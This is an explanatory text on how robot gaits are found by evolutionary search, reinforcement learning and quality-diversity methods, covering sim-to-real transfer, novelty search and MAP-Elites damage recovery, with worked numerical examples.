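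A year later, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues did the same with physics, in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*. They chose random values for quantities such as mass and friction at the start of each trial and kept them fixed throughout, which matches Jakobi's rule about varying things between trials. Mass and friction belong to the base set because a controller has to cope with them rather than ignore them.

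The controllers now learned by reinforcement learning, and a general physics engine had replaced Jakobi's 300 lines of code. Researchers also favoured accurate simulators again. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2018) improved the motor model in their simulator of the quadruped Minitaur and added the real control system's delays before randomising what remained uncertain.

Randomisation reduces performance. Suppose the longest stride that doesn't slip is 20 centimetres times the floor's coefficient of friction. If training covers coefficients from 0.4 to 0.8, an open-loop gait that must never slip is limited to strides of 8 centimetres, even on a floor that would allow 16. Extending the range to more slippery floors makes the gait safer but slower. A closed-loop controller with some memory can do better, because it can detect whether its feet slip and lengthen its stride if they don't.

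### A robot that works out its own shape

All these methods set the simulator, or the range of simulators, before the robot takes a step. Bongard, Zykov and Lipson (2006), in *Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling*, had a robot correct its simulator using its own movements. The robot had four legs, eight motorised joints and tilt sensors, and it started without information about how its parts fitted together.

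The robot made a movement and recorded how its body tilted. The program then used an evolutionary search to look for simulated bodies that would have tilted the same way under the same motor commands. Several bodies usually fit the first few readings, so the program kept a set of candidates and used them to choose the next movement.

The robot chose the movement for which the candidate models of its body gave the most different predictions. For example, three models might predict tilts of 10, 11 and 10 degrees if the robot raises its front legs, and 2, 9 and 16 degrees if it pushes with its left hind leg. Raising the front legs would barely help it tell the models apart. If it pushes with the hind leg and measures a tilt of 9 degrees, it can rule out the first and third models.

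After 16 movements, the robot used its best model as the simulator in an ordinary search for a gait, then performed the gait it found. When the experimenters removed part of a leg, the sensor readings no longer matched the model. The robot went back to modelling, revised its model of its body, and found a different gait.

The gait search needed no hardware trials, and the 16 exploratory movements didn't have to make the robot walk well. Evolving a gait on hardware, by comparison, takes hundreds of trials. But the method can discover only the kinds of error its models can represent. A search over body shapes can represent a shortened leg, while a worn, slippery foot would either go undetected or lead the search to an incorrect shape. A gait evolved in the corrected model can also still exploit the model's remaining errors. Later work on damage recovery chooses from a stored map of gaits and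 needs no new model of the body.

### Predicting which gaits will transfer

Koos, Mouret and Doncieux (2013), in *The Transferability Approach*, designed the search to avoid controllers that rely on the simulator's errors, rather than correcting those errors. They argued that simulated speed and successful transfer conflict, because the gaits that score highest in simulation are often those that exploit its errors. They therefore made transfer a second objective alongside the score.

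The program runs only a few gaits on the real robot, rather than measuring transfer directly for every one. It records how far each real trial departs from the simulated one and trains a predictor to estimate this disparity for all the other gaits. The predictor uses a short description of how the simulated robot behaves, on the assumption that gaits with similar behavior in simulation will have similar disparities.

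One simple way to predict is to average the disparities already measured, giving each a weight of 1/r², where r is the difference in behaviour between the tested gait and the new one. Suppose a shuffling gait had a disparity of 2 and a hopping gait one of 30. A new gait at a distance of 1 from the shuffle and 3 from the hop gets

(2 × 1 + 30 × 1/9) / (1 + 1/9) = 4.8

so the program expects it to transfer fairly well. A gait closer to the hop would get a much worse estimate, however fast it was in simulation.

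The search then keeps the gaits that no other gait beats on both objectives, as the DyRET experiments did with speed and stability. Koos and colleagues tested the approach on a wheeled robot and a four-legged walking robot with eight motors. They compared it with a noise-based method modelled on Jakobi's and with searches that optimised the behaviour on the robot itself. With their approach, about ten trials on each physical robot were enough to find controllers that worked well and transferred.

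Vice and colleagues describe a variant by Cully and Mouret (2016) in which a hexapod robot tested gaits from the simulation at regular intervals. A classifier learned from these tests which other gaits were likely to transfer to the robot. The method produced several hundred usable gaits for different speeds and directions.

Neither version can recover a gait that the simulator underrates, though both steer the search away from gaits that it overrates. If a fast gait works on the real robot but makes the simulated one fall over, it gets a low score and is never tested on the real robot, so the predictor's data doesn't include it.

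### What remains of the gap

By 2025, transferring controllers from simulation to real legged robots was routine, and the remaining difficulty was mostly with fast, whole-body movement. In *ASAP*, He, Gao and colleagues (2025) taught a humanoid robot to imitate agile human motions. They argue that adjusting a simulator by hand is laborious and that domain randomisation tends to produce overly cautious controllers. Their method trains a controller in simulation, runs it on the real robot and records the robot's movements. A second network then learns to alter the commands inside the simulator until the simulated robot moves like the recorded one, and the controller trains again in this corrected simulator. The robot followed the intended motions more closely than with randomisation or ordinary adjustment of the simulator.

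This is similar to the self-modelling robot of 2006, except that the correction is a neural network instead of a body shape. It also means that for the most agile movements, good simulators and randomisation still left an error large enough to be worth correcting with real data.

Evolved gaits also still behave differently on a real robot than in simulation. The damaged robot of 2025 veered off course more than its simulation predicted, and small errors are enough to cause this. Suppose a robot 30 centimetres wide should walk 3 metres straight ahead, but its left side moves 1% faster than the simulator predicts and its right side 1% slower. The distance along its path hardly changes, but the left side travels 6 centimetres farther than the right, which turns the robot by about 11 degrees. An open-loop gait cannot correct this, whereas a controller with a compass or a camera could do so within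 a few steps.

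## Genetic algorithms compared with other ways of learning to walk

To show that a genetic algorithm is the best way to find a gait, researchers need to test several search methods on the same robot, with the same starting gait and number of trials. Beating a hand-designed gait is not enough. Sony's AIBO made such a comparison possible because it was the standard robot in one league of RoboCup, an annual robot football competition. AIBO's built-in gait was slow and speed often decided matches, so several university teams searched for a faster one.

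### Four searches for the same trot

*Machine Learning for Fast Quadrupedal Locomotion* (Kohl and Stone, 2004) compares four search methods on one parameterised walk. The gait was a trot from the start, and each foot followed a half-ellipse. The methods searched for values of the twelve numbers that set the rest, including the size and position of the foot paths, the height of the body and the timing of the steps.

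In Kohl and Stone's experiment, three robots walked back and forth between landmarks and timed themselves, while a computer sent them new settings by wireless. Each gait's score was its average over three crossings. The only human work was changing the batteries, about once an hour. Each method tested 350 gaits in about three hours, and Kohl and Stone averaged two runs of each method.

| Method | How it chose the next gaits | Result |
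|---|---|---|
| Hill climbing | Moved to the best of several random variations | Beat the team's best hand-tuned gait |
| Amoeba | Kept 13 gaits and moved the worst across to the far side of the others | Improved on the starting gait |
| Genetic algorithm | Mutation and crossover, with similar gaits sharing a score | Improved on the starting gait |
| Policy gradient | Used the scores of all the variations to estimate how to change each number | 29.1 cm/s, the fastest |

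The team's best hand-tuned gait had reached 24.5 centimetres a second. Kohl and Stone were surprised that the two simpler methods did best. They measured how much of the range of possible gaits each method had explored, and the genetic algorithm and the amoeba method had covered far less than the other two. When they made both explore more, the amoeba method caught up with hill climbing, but the genetic algorithm improved only slightly.

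The genetic algorithm probably did worse partly because of its settings. Hill climbing changed each number by a fixed amount up or down, or left it alone. In the genetic algorithm, that amount was the largest change a mutation could make, and the typical mutation was about a third of it. With only 350 trials, a search that takes small steps cannot get far from where it started. Kohl and Stone later raised the mutation rate, but a higher rate only changes more of the numbers in each child and does not make the changes larger.

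Other teams did much better with evolution on the same kind of robot. Kohl and Stone report that a group at the University of Newcastle in Australia reached 29.6 centimetres a second with a genetic algorithm. At Carnegie Mellon University, Chernova and Veloso (2004), in *An Evolutionary Approach to Gait Learning for Four-Legged Robots*, matched the best earlier learned gaits and beat their own hand-tuned ones by about 20%. They chose evolution because it doesn't estimate a gradient, which they expected to make it less sensitive to noisy scores and less likely to get stuck in a local optimum. The three groups used different walking software and floors, so a gap of half a centimetre a second between them means little. Their results suggest that a well-tuned genetic algorithm and a well-tuned gradient method were about equally good at this task.

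The starting gait mattered more than the method. *Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning for Fast Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2004), Kohl and Stone's companion paper, describes running the same policy gradient search from four starting points. Random settings made the robots move so violently that they kept breaking. A slightly tuned gait led to 18.6 centimetres a second. A finely tuned one led to only 26.0, because the search first had to escape from a gait that every small change made worse. The best result came from a gait that someone had tuned only roughly. The fastest gait that the amoeba algorithm found in Kohl and Stone's preliminary tests reached 24.8.

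The winning gait also surprised its designers, who had assumed that an ideal trot always keeps two feet on the ground. The search set each foot to stay down for only 43% of the cycle, which leaves all four feet in the air for 14% of the time if the two diagonal pairs alternate exactly. This is an unintended solution by the definition used for evolved gaits, but a gradient method found it. Any automatic search that sets a gait's parameters can produce such surprises, not just evolution.

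### Turning scores into a direction

Kohl and Stone estimated a direction of improvement from 15 random variations of the current gait. In each variation, every one of the 12 numbers went up by a small fixed amount, went down by it, or stayed the same. For each number, the program then compared three averages: the scores of the gaits in which it had gone up, gone down and stayed. The adjustment to number n was

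Aₙ = (average score when raised) − (average score when lowered)

or zero if leaving it alone gave the best average. In their own illustration, the averages are 240 when a number is raised, 220 when it stays the same and 210 when it is lowered, so A is 30. If A for a second number is −40, the program raises the first and lowers the second in the ratio of three to four. A separate setting fixes the total length of the step.

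Every trial counts towards all 12 estimates, so the method needs fewer trials. Raising and lowering each number separately would take 24 gaits, and each estimate would rest on only two. Here each of the three averages covers about five gaits, and each gait is timed over three crossings, so one lucky crossing has little influence.

An evolution strategy in the modern sense works in nearly the same way. The program adds random changes to all of a controller's numbers, tests the results, and computes

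g = 1/(n × σ) × Σᵢ (Fᵢ × εᵢ)

Here n is the number of variations, εᵢ is the list of random changes in variation i, σ is the size of the changes, and Fᵢ is the score. Changes that lead to higher scores get more weight in the sum, so g points towards them. The program then moves the controller a short way in the direction of g and starts again.

For example, genome C of the invented hexapod that walked on two alternating tripods had a lag of 0.70 and a stride of 8 centimetres, and scored 48. The four combinations to test each raise or lower the lag by one unit, 0.05, and the stride by one unit, 0.5 centimetres.

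| Change in lag | Change in stride | Lag | Stride (cm) | Invented score (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 0.75 | 8.5 | 42.5 |
| −1 | −1 | 0.65 | 7.5 | 52.5 |
| +1 | −1 | 0.75 | 7.5 | 37.5 |
| −1 | +1 | 0.65 | 8.5 | 59.5 |

For the lag, the sum is 42.5 − 52.5 + 37.5 − 59.5 = −32, and dividing by four gives −8. For the stride, the same calculation gives +3. So shortening the lag by one unit should gain 8 centimetres, and lengthening the stride by one unit should gain 3. These estimates agree with the slopes of the scoring rule, although the program calculated them from only four scores, without access to the rule.

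A genetic algorithm given the same four trials would probably keep the last gait, perhaps cross it with the second, and discard the other two. The evolution strategy uses the bad gaits as much as the good ones, because a low score for a longer lag is evidence for a shorter one. But it adjusts a single controller, whereas a genetic algorithm can keep quite different gaits at once, as Rodney's population did with its wave and tripod walkers. The evolution strategy also does not much resemble the Berlin procedure of 1964, which kept or rejected one child at a time and never combined scores into a direction.

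Because g averages over nearby controllers, it remains usable where the score has no slope. Suppose a robot scores ten points per centimetre of stride up to 10 centimetres, but falls and scores zero beyond that. At 9.8 centimetres, following the slope would lengthen the stride. An evolution strategy that tests strides of 8.8 and 10.8 centimetres gets scores of 88 and 0, so it shortens the stride instead.

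The policy gradient methods that now dominate reinforcement learning put the randomness elsewhere. The controller is a network that gives a probability to each possible command, and the robot draws its commands from those probabilities at every moment of the trial. The estimate, averaged over trials, is

g = Σₜ Rₜ × ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

where sₜ is what the sensors read at time t, aₜ is the command drawn, π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the network gave it, and Rₜ is the reward that followed. The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the network's weights. The update makes commands more likely if good rewards followed them. It needs no formula for the robot or the floor, only for the network, and the programmer has that.

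By this standard, Kohl and Stone's method was closer to an evolution strategy than to a typical policy gradient, because it varied the numbers that describe the gait rather than the individual commands. They call it a degenerate form of policy gradient because the gait was essentially open-loop. Their comparison therefore shows that averaging over all the trials worked better than one version of breeding from the best, not that reinforcement learning beat evolution.

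### Simulated humanoids in 2017

The approach drew wide attention when Salimans, Ho and colleagues at OpenAI applied it to large neural networks. In *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017), they trained a simulated humanoid to walk. Reaching a score of 6,000 took about 11 hours on 18 processor cores and 10 minutes on 1,440. Using 80 times as many cores made the search more than 60 times as fast, which is unusually close to proportional.

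Evolution strategies are easy to split across many computers because the computers barely need to communicate. Each computer can regenerate the others' random changes from a shared list of random numbers, so it only has to send its score. On the harder walking tasks, the method needed up to ten times as many simulated steps as TRPO, a leading policy gradient method of the time, although it needed fewer on some simple tasks. Salimans and colleagues also saw humanoids that walked sideways or backwards, which they had never seen with TRPO.

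Later that year, Such, Madhavan and colleagues at Uber showed in *Deep Neuroevolution* that even a plain genetic algorithm, with mutation and no crossover, could train networks with over four million weights to play video games. But to teach the simulated humanoid to walk, it needed about 15 times as much computation as the evolution strategy, and it still did slightly worse. A likely reason is that balance depends on many weights at once, and a random mutation rarely improves them all, while the evolution strategy can adjust them together by moving in an averaged direction.

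Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) made both results look less remarkable. In *Simple Random Search Provides a Competitive Approach to Reinforcement Learning*, they used a relative of the evolution strategy on the same simulated walkers but replaced the deep network with a linear controller, in which each command is a weighted sum of the sensor readings. Their method matched the leading ones with at least 15 times less computation than the fastest competitor. The walkers used in 2017 were evidently easier to control than the use of large networks had suggested, so success on them was weak evidence that a method was good. Mania and colleagues also ran their search with 100 different sets of random numbers, and the results varied widely.

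### Thousands of robots on one graphics processor

Evolution strategies were attractive mainly because they could use many computers at once. Reinforcement learning caught up when simulators moved to graphics processors, which can simulate thousands of copies of a robot at the same time. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues used a single workstation to train the quadruped ANYmal to walk on flat ground in under four minutes and on uneven ground in about twenty. The controller then worked on the real robot.

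Most research groups trained legged robots this way in 2025 and 2026, usually with domain randomisation. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025) describes doing the same for humanoids on one consumer graphics card.

Once both methods can run in parallel, reinforcement learning gets more information from each trial. A 20-second walk with 50 commands a second yields 1,000 rewards, each tied to what the robot sensed and did at that moment. An evolution strategy reduces the same walk to one number, and it needs many such numbers to work out which of perhaps 100,000 weights improved the result. This matters far less for a gait defined by 12 or 20 numbers, so genetic algorithms and similar searches are still used mainly where the genome is short, the trials take place on hardware, or the design has no gradient.

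### Evolving the reward, or the body

A reward function is program code, and no derivative shows how to improve it. In *Eureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) had the language model GPT-4 read the simulator's code and a description of the task, then write 16 reward functions. A reinforcement learning program trained a controller with each one and scored the result by a separate measure of success, such as distance covered. GPT-4 then received the best reward function, with a record of how the value of each term had changed during training, and wrote 16 more. After five rounds, its reward functions beat those written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks.

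Eureka keeps the loop of variation, testing and selection, but its variations aren't random. The language model can identify a reward term that swamped the others and reduce it, while random mutation would make the same change only by chance. A follow-up, *DrEureka* (2024), also used the model to choose the ranges for domain randomisation. A real quadruped trained this way walked about 34% faster than one trained with human-designed settings. In both systems, people still wrote the measure of success, so a poor measure would lead to the wrong candidates being selected, as it did with Rodney.

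The structure of a robot's body also has no gradient, because limbs are added or removed whole. Gupta, Savarese and colleagues (2021), in *Embodied Intelligence via Learning and Evolution*, therefore used evolution to change the simulated bodies and reinforcement learning to teach each one to move. A child inherited its parent's body with a mutation, such as an added limb, but had to learn to control it from scratch. Each run tested about 4,000 bodies.

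Later generations learned faster than their ancestors, even though selection rewarded only how well a body moved at the end of training. A body that is easier to control moves better after the same amount of training, so selection favoured such bodies. Bodies that had evolved on rough ground also learned new tasks better than those from flat ground. This comes close to a new capability, since nobody had selected for the new tasks, but what evolved was a body better suited to learning, and it was tested only in simulation.

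### Legged metamachines: evolved or not?

In March 2026, engineers at Northwestern University published work on robots built from identical legs. The university's press release, *Evolved robots are born to run and refuse to die* (2026), describes the robots as the product of an algorithm that "bred" designs by combining or mutating them. Live Science's *AI compressed billions of years of evolution into seconds* also describes them in evolutionary terms. However, in the technical paper, *Agile legged locomotion in reconfigurable modular robots*, Yu, Matthews and colleagues (2025) report that they searched for bodies by Bayesian optimisation and trained the controllers by reinforcement learning. The paper describes no population of parents, crossover or mutation.

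Each module is a complete small robot, 62 centimetres long when fully extended. It consists of two rods joined by a sphere that holds a motor, a battery and a processor. It can roll, turn and jump on its own. Two modules can dock at any of 18 places on each and at three angles, which allows 435 different two-module designs. Five modules allow around 100 billion designs.

Yu and colleagues first generated 500,000 random designs and trained a neural network to compress each one into eight numbers, so that nearby points mostly stand for similar bodies. The Bayesian optimiser then built a statistical model that predicted the score of every untested point and the uncertainty of that prediction, and chose the point with the greatest expected improvement. If the best body so far scores 100, a new body certain to score 102 has an expected improvement of 2. A body equally likely to score 80 or 120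 has an expected improvement of 10, because a failure counts as zero improvement and only uses up a trial, so the optimiser would test this body first.

For each chosen body, the program tried 4,096 random starting poses with simple wave-like commands and kept the best one. Reinforcement learning then trained a controller for 400,000 steps, or about five and a half hours of simulated walking. The program used the average reward near the end of training as the body's score and fed it back into the statistical model.

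So no part of this used a genetic algorithm. Each new body is a prediction from all the earlier results, not an altered copy of a successful parent. The procedure still resembles evolution in a broader sense, since it tests many bodies and uses good scores to guide later choices. Sam Kriegman, who led the work, uses that sense when he talks about mutation and selection in the release. Northwestern University's claim that this was the first evolved robot to set foot outdoors also depends on it. An earlier version of the paper called a body's score its "fitness", but the February 2026 version calls it "performance". Yu and colleagues did not run a genetic algorithm on the same bodies, so nobody knows whether one would have found better or worse designs.

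Yu and colleagues built four robots. An optimiser had found three of the designs, with three, four and five modules, and people had designed the fourth, a five-module quadruped. Of the optimised designs, the three-module robot was the fastest and the five-module robot the slowest, both in simulation and on a real flat floor. But the fastest design also had the most human help. For that search, the team discarded bodies with more than one unpaired leg and required symmetrical poses with the joints off the floor, rules that the other two searches did not have.

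Outdoors, the robots crossed sand, mud, grass, tree roots, leaves, mulch, gravel, bricks and concrete, using only internal sensors. They could also turn in mid-air and get back up after someone flipped them over with a plank. Getting up was a separate skill with its own reward for returning upright, and the software switched to it whenever it detected a fall, so it was not a new capability here.

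The best-known result about these robots' toughness comes from amputation tests on the quadruped that people had designed, not on a body that the search produced. The eight-number code could not represent this quadruped properly. When the network compressed and rebuilt it, the resulting robot had a longer spine and a single hind leg. Yu and colleagues trained separate controllers for the intact robot, for one with a leg missing, for one without hind legs and for a lone module. They then trained a single network, of the kind that underlies language models, to imitate all of them. It received the last three seconds of sensor readings and commands but no information about which modules were still attached, so it had to infer the damage from how the body responded.

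The new controller moved the robot farther forward than the original walking controller did when one hind leg, both hind legs or all but one module were missing. On the undamaged robot, the two controllers did not differ significantly. The tests cut each limb at a random point, whereas training had always removed whole modules. However, the original controller had never been trained with any damage, so a controller trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on randomly damaged bodies would have been a stronger baseline.

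The harder tests took place in simulation, with kinds of damage that were absent from training: two diagonally opposite legs missing, three legs missing, or one or two motors dead but still attached. The new controller beat the original in nearly all of these too, so it had learned something more general than how to handle the four cases it was trained on. It did so, though, by imitating controllers that reinforcement learning had trained for damage, and neither evolution nor the optimiser had designed the robot's body.

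## Searching for many different gaits instead of one best gait

A search that rewards distance or speed works only if small gains in the score lead towards a good walk, and sometimes they lead away from it. Suppose the first generation of controllers for a two-legged robot includes one that throws the body forward, so that the robot lands 1.2 metres from where it started. Another shifts the weight onto one foot and swings the other leg, but the robot topples after 0.3 metres. The second controller is much closer to walking, yet selection for distance discards it and breeds from the first. The descendants lunge 1.3 metres, then 1.4, but no small change to their controllers produces a walk.

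Researchers call a score like this deceptive. Selection has plenty of differences in score to act on, unlike in the bootstrap problem that Rodney's designers faced, but it leads to controllers that small changes can't improve. If designers know the intermediate steps in advance, they can reward them separately, as in staged evolution.

### From an alien face to a car

One way around deception came from Picbreeder, a website for breeding pictures. A user picks parents from a set of images and receives a new set of mutated offspring. Each image comes from a mathematical function that the user never sees. Lehman and colleagues report that Kenneth Stanley, one of the site's creators, was breeding variations of a picture that resembled an alien's face when he noticed that the eyes had moved down and now looked like wheels. A few generations later, he had a picture of a car.

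Someone trying to breed a car would have had no reason to keep an alien's face. Stanley concluded that a search might do better without a goal if it kept whatever was new. An anecdote about pictures is weak evidence, especially since a person chose the parents and could recognise a wheel when one appeared. But the same algorithm could not find Picbreeder images again when experimenters later set them as its target.

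Stanley and Joel Lehman turned the idea into an algorithm called novelty search, which they first published in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* (Lehman and Stanley, 2008). They tested it on a walking robot in *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011).

### Scoring a controller by how unusual it is

Novelty search leaves most of a genetic algorithm as it was and replaces the fitness function. The designer first chooses a behaviour description, a short list of numbers that records what the robot did in its trial. It might hold only the place where the robot finished. The program also keeps an archive of earlier behaviours that were unusual when they appeared. It scores a new behaviour x by its average distance from the k most similar behaviours in the archive and the current population:

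ρ(x) = (1/k) × Σᵢ dist(x, μᵢ)

Here μᵢ is the i-th nearest neighbour of x, the sum runs from 1 to k, and "dist" is the measure of difference the designer chose. If ρ exceeds a set threshold, x enters the archive too. The controllers with the highest ρ become parents.

In this made-up example, the description is just the robot's finishing position along a line, k is 2, and earlier robots finished at 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 1.2 metres.

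| New robot finishes at | Two nearest neighbours | Novelty score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 m | 0.3 m and 0.5 m | 0.10 |
| −0.6 m (falls backwards) | 0.2 m and 0.3 m | 0.85 |
| 2.0 m | 1.2 m and 0.5 m | 1.15 |

Falling backwards scores far more than another short fall forwards, although it takes the robot the wrong way. But once the robot that reached 2.0 metres is in the archive, the next one to finish there scores only 0.4. After the search has covered the easy ways of falling, a robot can do something new only by staying up for longer. Lehman and Stanley expected walking to appear this way, as one more new behaviour.

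### The biped experiment

The simulated robot had no torso, spherical feet, and two legs with three degrees of freedom each, two at the hip and one at the knee. A recurrent neural network controlled it, and the network's only sensor inputs were whether each foot was touching the ground. The designers built in neither rhythm nor symmetry between the legs, though most earlier work on bipeds had supplied one or the other. NEAT evolved the networks, starting from small ones.

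Lehman and Stanley made 50 runs with each of two scores and kept all other settings the same. One score was the square of the distance between the robot's starting and finishing positions. The other was novelty, with a behaviour description that recorded the position of the robot's centre of mass once a second. Each trial lasted 15 simulated seconds or until the robot fell.

| | Selected for novelty | Selected for distance |
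|---|---|---|
| Average distance of the best walkers | 4.04 m | 2.88 m |
| Standard deviation | 2.57 m | 1.04 m |
| Farthest walk in any run | 13.7 m | 6.8 m |
| Average connections in the best networks | 88 | 273 |

Only three of the 50 distance runs produced a robot that went farther than four metres. More than 40% of the distance runs ended with a robot that took fewer than four steps, which fits the idea that they got stuck on lunging. Novelty search found a repeating gait in 80% of its runs. It was also much less predictable, with a large standard deviation, and many of its runs ended with a poor walker.

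The search still rewarded distance indirectly, because the behaviour description used squared distances from the start and the program then squared the differences between descriptions. At the final second, robots that have gone 3 and 4 metres differ by (16 − 9)² = 49, while robots that have gone 0 and 1 metre differ by only 1. Going far was therefore a very good way to be novel. The experiment shows that this indirect reward worked better than the direct one, which is surprising, but it doesn't show that walking emerges when the score is unrelated to distance.

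Selecting for distance can also work on two legs. In *Evolution of Central Pattern Generators for Bipedal Walking*, Reil and Husbands (2002) evolved networks that made a simulated biped walk stably in a straight line, and Lehman and Stanley list this among the experiments that measured distance travelled. *Measuring NEAT Performance on a Variably Deceptive Bipedal Walking Task*, a study inspired by Lehman and Stanley's 2011 work, reports the opposite of their result, with NEAT using an ordinary fitness function beating novelty search by a substantial margin in every experiment. Distance is probably more deceptive with some bodies, networks and simulators than with others, and novelty search has an advantage only where the deception is strong.

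### Getting lost among new behaviours

The obvious objection to novelty search is that there are too many ways to be new. If a behaviour description has 30 numbers and each can take ten distinguishable values, there are 10³⁰ possible descriptions, and nearly all describe useless behaviours. The novelty score can also become uninformative. When many numbers vary independently, a behaviour's nearest and farthest neighbours are almost equally far away, so all behaviours score about the same.

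Lehman and Stanley tested the objection in a simulated maze where a wheeled robot had to reach a goal and several dead ends ended near the goal. Selection for closeness to the goal solved the maze in 3 of 40 runs, and novelty search solved it in 39. They then described the robot's behaviour by 200 positions along its route (400 numbers) instead of its final position alone (two numbers). Novelty search did about as well as before.

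They attribute this to NEAT. Small networks produce simple behaviour, so the search tries simple routes before chaotic ones, however many chaotic ones exist. That may be right, but the test was also easier than the 400-number description makes it seem. A robot can't jump from one side of a maze to the other, so each position nearly determines the next, and there are far fewer really different routes than a description that long could represent.

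In another of their tests, they removed two of the maze's outer walls, which hurt novelty search more. It succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, compared with 2 of 100 for selection by closeness. A robot could now finish somewhere new just by driving into the empty space at a slightly different angle, without any skill at avoiding walls. The number of possible behaviours therefore matters less than whether robots can find new ones without becoming more skilled. Gravity limits a walking robot much as the outer walls limited the maze robot, because a robot that keeps falling over soon exhausts the places it can reach.

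When a task doesn't stop robots from being novel in trivial ways, designers can add a limit. Lehman and Stanley suggest counting novelty only among robots that pass some minimal test, much as an animal can live in any way that lets it reproduce. Others reward novelty and performance together. When Mouret repeated the maze experiment in 2009, rewarding novelty alone found solutions fastest, but rewarding both found more exact ones. Even where novelty search works, it is weak at refining solutions, because once a robot has walked in a certain way, walking slightly better in that way is hardly new.

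### One champion for each kind of behaviour

When a search rewards both novelty and speed, a slow crawl and a fast run are both worth keeping, but the crawl always loses if all gaits are ranked together by speed. Lehman and Stanley therefore compared each candidate only with the 15 whose behaviour was most similar. This type of search, which keeps the best solution found for each of many kinds of behaviour, is now called quality-diversity search.

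The simplest version is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, set out as follows:

1. The designer chooses a performance score, such as speed, and a few features in which the solutions should differ. Dividing each feature into ranges produces a grid of cells.
2. The program tests some random genomes and puts each one in the cell that matches its features. If two belong in the same cell, it keeps the one with the higher score.
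3. It picks a filled cell at random, each with the same chance, and makes a mutated copy of the genome stored there.
4. It tests the copy, measuring both its features and its score.
5. If the copy's cell is empty, the copy goes in. If another genome occupies the cell, the better of the two stays and the program discards the other.
6. It repeats steps 3 to 5 until the time runs out.

In an invented example, the two features are the shares of time that a robot's front feet and hind feet spend on the ground, each divided into low, medium and high. The score is speed in centimetres a second. The map starts with four random genomes.

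| Genome | Parent | Front feet | Hind feet | Speed | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | Random | High | High | 2 | Enters an empty cell |
| Q | Random | Medium | High | 5 | Enters an empty cell |
| R | Random | High | High | 4 | Replaces P |
| S | Random | Low | High | 1 | Enters an empty cell |
| T | S | Medium | Medium | 6 | Enters an empty cell |
| U | Q | Medium | High | 3 | Slower than Q, discarded |
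| V | R | Low | High | 2 | Replaces S |
| W | T | High | High | 7 | Replaces R |

The map now holds four gaits:

| | Hind feet low | Hind feet medium | Hind feet high |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Front feet high** | – | – | W, 7 |
| **Front feet medium** | – | T, 6 | Q, 5 |
| **Front feet low** | – | – | V, 2 |

The fastest gait, W, descends from S, the slowest of the first four. If selection had been proportional to speed, S would have had a one in twelve chance of becoming a parent at each draw. Here its chance was one in three, because it was the only gait of its kind. W also took over a cell that neither its parent nor its grandparent had occupied. Mouret and Clune call this goal switching, and they found similar detours in the ancestry of neural networks evolved to recognise patterns. On that problem, MAP-Elites even found better single solutions than an evolutionary algorithm that searched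 only for the best one. Mouret and Clune describe these experiments as preliminary and subject to change.

MAP-Elites is also easier to run than novelty search, because placing a new genome takes one comparison with the occupant of its cell instead of a search for its nearest neighbours. But the designer has to keep the number of features small, since each additional feature multiplies the number of cells. Some cells also stay empty, and the designer can't tell from an empty cell whether no robot can behave that way or the search just hasn't found one that does.

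### Thirteen thousand ways for a hexapod to walk

In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014), Cully, Clune and colleagues used such a map to let a damaged robot find a new gait. Their six-legged robot had 18 motors, and its open-loop controller used six numbers per leg to set the size, timing and shape of the leg's swing and lift. Each of the 36 numbers could take 21 values, so there were about 4 × 10⁴⁷ possible controllers.

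The map's six features were the duty factors of the robot's six legs, meaning the share of time each leg spent on the ground. Each duty factor fell into one of five classes (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1), so the map had 5⁶ = 15,625 cells. Performance was the distance the robot covered in five seconds. MAP-Elites started with 400 random controllers and tested 40 million in all on a simulated, undamaged robot. This took two weeks on a 16-core computer. The same tests on a real hexapod would have taken more than six years of continuous walking.

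The finished map held about 13,000 gaits. Cully and colleagues also filled maps with random controllers to check whether breeding from stored gaits helped. After 20 million trials each, MAP-Elites had filled 83% of the cells with gaits that averaged 0.22 metres per second, while random sampling had filled 55% with gaits that averaged 0.06.

### Choosing a new gait after an injury

The robot carries the map. A depth camera measures its walking speed, and if the speed drops by more than a set amount, the robot tries other gaits from the map. Unlike the self-modelling robot of 2006, it doesn't work out what has broken.

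The choice of gaits uses Bayesian optimisation, the method that also chose bodies for the legged metamachines. Here the simulated speeds in the map serve as the first predictions, and every real trial corrects them. After a single trial, and ignoring measurement noise, the new prediction for a gait x is

new prediction = simulated speed of x + w × (measured speed − simulated speed of the tested gait)

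The weight w depends on how similar x is to the tested gait. With Cully and colleagues' settings, w is 1 for the tested gait, about 0.75 for a gait that differs by 0.25 in one leg's time on the ground, and about 0.06 for one that differs by 1.

Suppose the map's fastest gait should reach 0.40 metres a second, but the damaged robot manages only 0.10, an error of −0.30. The program applies 0.75 of that error to a close neighbour, so the neighbour's predicted speed drops from 0.38 to 0.155. The predicted speed of a gait that differs by 1 in the use of one leg drops only from 0.30 to about 0.28, so the robot tries that gait next. One bad trial thus lowers the predicted speeds of a whole family of gaits that depend on the broken leg. The program also adds a small bonus for uncertainty, which favours kinds of gait that the robot hasn't tried.

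The robot stops searching once its best measured speed is at least 90% of the highest prediction left in the map. In the example, if the second gait reaches 0.26 metres a second, the search ends unless the program predicts more than about 0.29 for another gait.

Cully and colleagues tested the real robot in six conditions. They built eight maps and ran the procedure five times with each map in each condition, for 240 tests in all. The table compares the median speeds, in metres per second, with those of a standard hand-designed tripod gait.

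| Condition | Tripod gait | Gait from the map |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

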